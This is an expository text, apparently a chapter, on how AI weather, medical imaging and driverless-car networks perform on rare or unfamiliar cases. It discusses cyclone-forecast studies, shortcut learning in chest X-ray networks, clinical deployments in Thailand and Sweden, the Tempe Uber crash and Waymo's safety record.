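GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. Newer networks produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows how uncertain the weather is. In October 2026, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared three of these newer networks (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength. Their paper, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, used about 50 forecasts from each model for every storm.

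The team measured how much probability each ensemble placed around the storm's true position. On storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble in 68% of cases and FourCastNet 3 beat it in 58%. On storms from 2025, FGN beat it in about 90% of cases and a newer version of GenCast in 78%. These figures exclude 31 of the 178 storms because too few of their forecasts contained an identifiable cyclone.

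In 2025 both FGN and GenCast still tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble was within 10% on average. Engineers had fine-tuned both networks on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds than ERA5, but the forecast storms looked more like ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data still influence the forecasts. The results are an improvement for known kinds of cyclone, but the team didn't withhold any storms from training, so the results don't show whether the networks can forecast gray swans.

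*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, October 2026) tests a network called StormGen on storms withheld from its training. StormGen generates possible rainfall sequences for southeast Texas from the first hours of a storm. The team withheld the 96 stretches of rain with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017, and then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

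StormGen had an easier task than the network in the cyclone experiment, so the two results need not conflict. The team gave StormGen a setting for extreme storms, based on the training data, whereas a forecasting network has to work out from the weather that a storm will become extreme. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet. For two watersheds north of Houston, its median rainfall for Harvey's next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The study shows that a network can generate plausible storms beyond its training set, which is useful for testing flood defences, but it does not show that a network can forecast them.

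### Missing data or something else?

A network might forecast extremes as too weak because of its training objective as well as missing data. Many networks are trained to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. Suppose 30 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring grid squares, with equal probability. A network that forecasts all 30 mm on one square has a squared error of 0 if it is right and $30^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}800$ if it is wrong, for an average of 900. Forecasting 15 mm on both squares gives $15^2 + 15^2 = 450$ every time. Training therefore favours forecasts of moderate rain over a wide area, even when heavy rain is certain to fall somewhere within it.

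The Dubai study found signs of this smoothing. FuXi predicted less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, although its training was the same for both forecasts. GraphCast underestimated the five heaviest comparable storms in its test years, forecasting peaks of 30 to 60 mm when 90 to 100 mm fell. Heavier storms were rare in its training data but did occur, including a similar one with 126 mm.

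Smoothing also makes the results on records harder to interpret. A forecast that averages over possible outcomes will fall short on days chosen because the outcome was extreme, even if the training data contain many similar days, and the shortfall will grow with the margin by which the record is broken. HRES also uses a finer grid than the networks. But smoothing should matter least in short forecasts, when fewer outcomes are still possible, which is where the networks did worst compared with HRES. Missing data is therefore probably part of the explanation, though comparing finished models can't show how large a part.

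Ensembles can avoid much of the smoothing if engineers train them with a suitable loss. FGN and FourCastNet 3 use the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $y$ is what happened and $X$ and $X'$ are two randomly chosen forecasts from the ensemble. Lower is better, and the second term rewards variety. In the rain example, an ensemble with 30 mm on a given square in half its forecasts and none in the rest scores 7.5 for that square. An ensemble with 15 mm in every forecast scores 15. Since FGN's peak winds were still too weak, single-valued forecasts can't be the only cause either.

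Resolution was another possible cause, because a 28 km grid is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind network that uses the same grid but learns from ECMWF's global data together with a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones that includes their true maximum winds. Three days ahead, its wind forecasts were 3.75 knots (about 7 km/h) more accurate on average than those of HAFS, a specialised American physics-based model with a much finer grid. Its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

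A coarse input grid therefore does not prevent good forecasts of cyclone strength. Earlier networks forecast winds that were too weak largely because they were trained to reproduce data with the same error. The problem was more with the labels than with missing storms, and better labels largely fixed it. But the network trained on those labels had seen many strong cyclones, so its success doesn't show that it could forecast a storm stronger than all of them.

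The removal experiment is still the best evidence on storms absent from the training data, because it held the loss, grid and type of forecast fixed. Giving rare events more weight in the loss can't help with events that never occur in training. Engineers would need to add examples, which physics-based models can supply. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) and produced a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's but a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower.

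Such examples are most useful if researchers also know how rare they are. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of simulated weather, but it misestimated the frequency of severe heatwaves, even those that happen about once a decade. The team then used the network only to judge which runs of the physics-based simulation were heading towards a heatwave, copied those runs and stopped others. With 400 runs at a time, this gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The test used only a simplified climate model, so the frequencies are not estimates for the real world.

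### What forecasting centres use

ECMWF has run an ensemble version of AIFS operationally since 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble. The US National Hurricane Center received experimental forecasts from Google DeepMind's cyclone network during the 2025 Atlantic season, and its forecasters have begun to use them to prepare official forecasts. The forecasters combine guidance from several models, most of them physics-based. In tests on past storms, adding the network to this combination reduced position errors by an average of 28% and wind speed errors by 6%. At longer lead times, the existing combination predicted wind speed better than the network alone, so Alet and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still add substantial value.

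Other weather services are developing similar systems. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of learned, physics-based and hybrid models with forecasts from 11 institutions, including the national weather services of Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK. They write that current networks cannot directly replace physics-based models, because the networks produce only some of the variables forecasters need and make systematic errors in dangerous weather. In the hybrids, a network guides the large-scale weather patterns while a physics-based model calculates the details.

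Physics-based models serve as a backup, and networks also depend on them for their starting point. Google DeepMind's cyclone network begins each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, which combines new observations with a physics-based forecast. A centre that wanted to rely on networks alone would also need another way to produce this estimate.

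## Medical imaging networks in new hospitals

Doctors often wait much longer than weather forecasters to learn whether a prediction was right, so hospitals depend more on tests before deployment. In one such test, called external validation, researchers run a finished network on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data.

Hospitals differ in several ways at once. They buy scanners from different makers and process the images differently. A hospital with a large intensive care unit has sicker patients than an outpatient clinic, and some diseases are more common among them. Labels differ too, because most large X-ray collections use software to extract them from radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that the software labelled as pneumonia, although it concludes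 "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of how much these differences matter. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained one convolutional architecture on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, then tested each network on X-rays it had not seen. The table gives each network's AUC, which is how often it scores an X-ray with pneumonia above one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

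| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at only one of the first two hospitals did worse at the other. Their smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

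The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. In about 73% of pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first is therefore from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A program that ignored the images and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score would rank all these pairs correctly. About 25% of pairs come from a single hospital, and the program would get half of those right by guessing, so its AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

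A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The team trained another network to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Covering the markers would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because most other regions of the image also contained clues.

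To test whether unequal disease rates encourage the shortcut, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
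| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the pooled test predicted the Indiana result almost exactly. When the rates were unequal, the pooled score rose by up to 0.16, but the Indiana score did not. It may even have fallen, though Indiana had so few cases that the decline could be due to chance.

The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on the held-out test than against pooling the hospitals' data. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, so the extra data may have helped. But an engineer with only the pooled test would have expected a score of 0.931, and the network scored 0.815 in Indiana. To catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it had to falsely flag 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% of those in Indiana.

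The disease rates differed partly because many of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai's software counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different makers, and a network distinguished images from the two without a mistake in 6,254 cases. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of scanner was another possible shortcut. The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only after the network had detected it.

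### How researchers located the COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from a different source. A network could classify every image correctly by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

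Using more similar sources didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on the Valencia data, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when the COVID-19 test cases were limited to patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist, so it is unlikely that the disease was just harder to see in the external images.

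To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team then trained a generative network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like COVID-19 cases, and vice versa. The generative network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

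These methods suggest which features matter, but editing the images gives more direct evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the prediction for each image moved towards the group its new marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the predicted odds of disease.

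External validation can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in a similar way between COVID-19 images and the others, so a network could use position to score well on either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is partly an inference, because they did not measure how much of the networks' performance on the external test came from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could affect hospitals everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients in the emergency department who have not yet been treated.

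A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19 images and others. It found them in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful collection can therefore remove some shortcuts, though networks can also use markers in the image and patient positioning.

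### How much accuracy networks lose

The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies looked for failures, so they don't show what is typical. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies with external validation, published from 2015 to early 2021. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). About half of the algorithms therefore lost little or no performance.

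The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss. This is only weak evidence that design doesn't matter, because the studies differed in disease, scan type and performance measure. A summary from the Radiological Society of North America also warns of publication bias and says that a higher external score may come from leaked data or an unrepresentative test set.

Newer studies have found similar losses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median AUC loss of about 0.03, but only six studies met its criteria. The loss in specificity, the share of healthy people whom a network correctly clears, was sometimes much larger. When one network for detecting broken necks was tested on older trauma patients, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, stayed at about 85%, but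 its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. That test included only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without.

Rafferty and Rajan measured much larger losses when they trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public X-ray datasets. The table gives the AUC for one of them, DenseNet-161, averaged over five conditions and a "no finding" category.

| Trained on | Stanford | Boston | NIH | Spain |
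|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| Boston | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| Spain | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Many of the external scores are close to guessing. They are also far below those in most published studies, so something in the set-up, such as how the researchers matched labels between datasets, may have contributed. Changing the architecture didn't solve the problem. All seven architectures scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when trained on Boston data and tested on Stanford data, even though the same software had labelled both datasets. From Stanford to Spain, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.88. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network with only one random seed, so some of that range may come from chance in training, as with the retinal networks that D'Amour's team tested on a new camera.

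The networks' decision thresholds also transferred badly. A ResNet-50 trained at Stanford had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 79% there. With the same thresholds in Boston, its sensitivity rose to 90% but its specificity fell to 32%, so it would have sent most patients without a given condition for unnecessary checks. A hospital with enough labelled cases can reset the thresholds, and retraining on local data can help more. According to *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in Thailand, local adaptation closed much of the gap for Thai patients in the team's earlier work.

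A network's performance can drop even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose X-rays extended almost a year beyond the first set. Its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

An external score can also be misleadingly high. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray networks, every method did better on the external images than on the internal ones. But there were only 79 external images, and the organisers had chosen them by searching reports for particular conditions and asking radiologists to confirm the findings. The organisers warn against concluding from these scores that the networks generalise reliably between hospitals.

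### Large pretrained medical models

Medical researchers now often start from large models pretrained on images from many sources. Like CLIP, some of these can classify an X-ray by comparing it with a written description, so a hospital doesn't have to train a classifier. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested three such medical models and one general model on tuberculosis, using 12,200 X-rays from four datasets.

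For each model, researchers chose the threshold that caught 95% of tuberculosis cases in one set of X-rays, then applied it unchanged to four other sets. The models caught at least 95% of cases in only 4 of the 16 tests. Changing the wording of the description also altered the AUC in 21 of 48 comparisons.

The results depended heavily on which patients without tuberculosis were used for comparison. When the team compared the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays with 800 from people who had other illnesses, instead of 800 from healthy people, the AUC fell by between 0.075 and 0.306, depending on the model. On Vietnamese X-rays, all three medical models tended to give pneumonia and lung tumours higher tuberculosis scores than tuberculosis itself. These models may have learned to recognise abnormal lungs in general, so they could score well in a test against healthy people but be of little use in a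 clinic where many patients have coughs from other illnesses.

Akhtar and colleagues also trained a network on tuberculosis labels in the ordinary way. Its AUC was 0.999 on held-out images and 0.629 on each of two external datasets. The datasets define tuberculosis differently, which may explain some of the drop.

Large models for pathology, which analyse images of stained tissue, also pick up where an image comes from. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, and de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly this affects ten models. They took 2,000 small images of five cancers from five medical centres and found the 50 images that each model represented as most similar to each one. Their robustness index is

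$$R = \frac{\text{number of these neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of these neighbours from the same centre}}.$$

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the output of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer 83.0% of the time. When the nearest images led to a wrong diagnosis with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading images came from the patient's own centre, compared with 20% expected by chance. The centre therefore affected the diagnoses as well as the model's internal representation. However, the study didn't measure accuracy at a centre absent from the data.

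Larger pretraining sets seem to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes Kömen and co-authors' analysis of 20 pathology models, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). None was fully robust, and correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

External validation normally uses images that a hospital has already stored, so it can miss problems that arise when staff take the images and wait for a result. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied these problems in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The clinics used a Google network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

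Before clinics had the network, nurses photographed patients' retinas and typically emailed the pictures to a specialist, who replied in one to two weeks. The network could give a result while the patient was still there. But its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the network rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

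Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image. The clinics also had to send each image to Google's servers, and slow internet added to the delays. An upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

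An earlier validation with Thai patients had not revealed the problem because it included only gradable images. Rejecting a poor image is safer than grading it unreliably, but it helps patients only if someone else can examine them soon. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to the technology news site Fudzilla.

When the network produced a result, it was usually correct. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. Retinal specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Google has since reported that its retinal model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

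### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that an imaging network can help in routine care comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared screening supported by a commercial network, Transpara, with standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Transpara rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10, and this score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read the images. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

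Radiologists with the network detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from flagging more healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with the network, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the network was unlikely to have increased such cancers by more than 18%.

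The trial measured how well radiologists and the network performed together. It didn't test whether the network was as accurate in Sweden as in its developers' own tests, and the network could have helped even if it had lost some accuracy. But for a hospital deciding whether to use such a network, the effect on patients matters more than the size of any drop in accuracy.

### Why the results differed

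The successful system had better training data in several respects. Its developers used more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the images came from several manufacturers' machines and from institutions around the world. It also describes a test on a complete screening population that was not used to develop the network.

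| | Pneumonia and COVID-19 studies | Thai clinics | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | One or two main sources, often with labels from software | High-quality retinal images | Many sources and makers, with biopsy-confirmed cancers |
| Test | Stored X-rays from other hospitals | Observation in clinics, and a study of patients during screening | Randomised comparison of patients during screening |
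| Human role | None | Nurses took the images, and specialists saw patients whose images failed | At least one radiologist read every mammogram |
| Main result | Accuracy fell because networks used shortcuts | Usually accurate, but many images rejected | More cancers found with no loss of specificity |

These cases also differ in disease and type of image, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed. Varied data and reliable labels probably made the Swedish system less likely to rely on shortcuts. The human role explains more of the contrast with Thailand, where the network was also accurate. A Swedish radiologist could read a mammogram whatever the network's output, but a Thai patient whose photograph was rejected had to make another journey.

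### What regulators ask for

Regulators can require a trial before a company sells a system, but a hospital that buys it generally doesn't have to repeat the trial on its own patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first autonomous retinal system in 2018 after a trial of 900 patients in primary care. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician. The FDA cleared another system, EyeArt, in 2020, and researchers later tested it on 30,000 patients at three British screening centres. Fudzilla reported that Google's system had a European CE mark, which also covered its use in Thailand, while the company was still waiting for FDA approval. The system still had the problems with lighting and internet connections despite its CE mark.

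Under reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD-AI, researchers are expected to describe external tests in their publications, but the guidelines don't require hospitals to run their own. Local testing can also require a lot of data. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 confirmed cases. If 1% of its X-rays show the disease, as in Indiana, it needs about 14,000 X-rays.

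## Driverless cars on public roads

A driverless car has to act on its networks' outputs within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to check them first, as doctors usually do with an imaging network's output. Its developers therefore need other safeguards.

### How networks fit into a driving system

Most driving systems do three jobs. Perception turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Developers use neural networks for some or all of these jobs and combine them with hand-written rules, such as a limit on how hard the car may brake.

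A driverless car has several sources of information. In 2018, Uber's test cars had eleven cameras, eight radars, a detailed map of each route and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for information about unusual situations.

A network's mistake doesn't always cause a crash. If the perception system labels a cyclist as a pedestrian but gets the position and speed right, the car may still leave enough room. If a camera misses someone in the dark, the lidar may detect them. But later stages can make an early mistake worse, as they did in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

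### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline from the car's own data:

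| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
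| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor faults and tracked the woman until the crash. Its radar first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, which was early enough to stop. By simple arithmetic, a car at 44 mph could stop in about 41 metres within the system's own braking limits.

The car didn't brake in time because the system kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's lane. Whenever her label changed, the prediction software discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an object labelled "other" was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. Neither assumption fitted her, because she was walking steadily across the road.

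A correct label might not have been enough either. The software gave pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second. Engineers had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres and to let the operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid the crash within its limits, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and began a plan to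 slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

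The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely checked the videos that would have revealed phone use.

### Which parts of the design failed in Tempe?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Sorting the findings by design step gives a different view:

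| Part of the design | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Training data | No finding on whether examples of people pushing bicycles were missing |
| Architecture | No finding |
| Training procedure | No finding |
| Surrounding software | Discarded tracking history, no goal of crossing away from crosswalks, delayed braking, disabled Volvo system |
| Oversight | One operator, few checks on phone use, no safety division |

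The labels were wrong and unstable, so the networks may have had serious faults. In one passage, the NTSB blames a design that didn't consider pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and in another it says that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. But neither explanation shows whether more data, another architecture or different training would have produced the right label.

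Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing between crosswalks. Uber even trained its operators to expect them. The company had the relevant experience but hadn't built it into the prediction software. This differs from the case of the weather network, where researchers removed cyclones from the training data.

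After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several parts of the system by then, so the simulation can't show which change was necessary.

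### Waymo's recalls and freeway pause

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since issued several recalls, which for a driverless car usually means updating the software. It issued one in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

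The problem continued after the June recall. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

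Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a fix for it. Meanwhile, the company continued to test on freeways with trained staff in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

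It isn't clear from these accounts why the cars entered the closed lanes. The perception network may have missed the cones because its training data included few closures at freeway speeds. Or the system may have relied too much on a map that showed the lane as open. It may instead have detected the closure but had no rule for leaving the lane safely. Each problem would need a different fix, and only the first would require new training data.

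Companies must report crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with a written description. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read these descriptions for crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that companies had redacted information from nearly all of them, and sometimes the entire text. Even a complete description of who hit whom would not show whether perception, prediction or planning had failed. The Tempe investigation is unusual because Uber gave investigators the system's internal labels and predicted paths.

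### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company counts every crash in which anyone was reported injured, whoever was at fault.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical test. The closed-lane incidents would not have affected the comparison anyway, because they caused no crashes. Driverless cars can therefore have a low crash rate on city streets and still behave dangerously in rare conditions, just as a network can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable.

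The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo uses police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. By rough arithmetic, the reduction would still be about 74% without this correction. The company can't adjust for the time of day. Its cities also get little snow, so the result doesn't apply to winter driving elsewhere.

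Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by car insurers, independently found a similar reduction using different methods. They judged from each crash description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and compared the crashes that would have been reported with police records for human drivers.

| | Waymo's analysis | Insurance Institute's analysis |
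|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human drivers | Areas where Waymo drives, with a correction for unreported crashes | Whole urban areas, police reports only |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The agreement is reassuring, but the underlying rates differ by more than a factor of two. In San Francisco, the human rate is 6.71 in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the Institute's, which also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. The reduction there is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the Institute's.

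Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate across all severities was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes.

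Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the Institute's analysis. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

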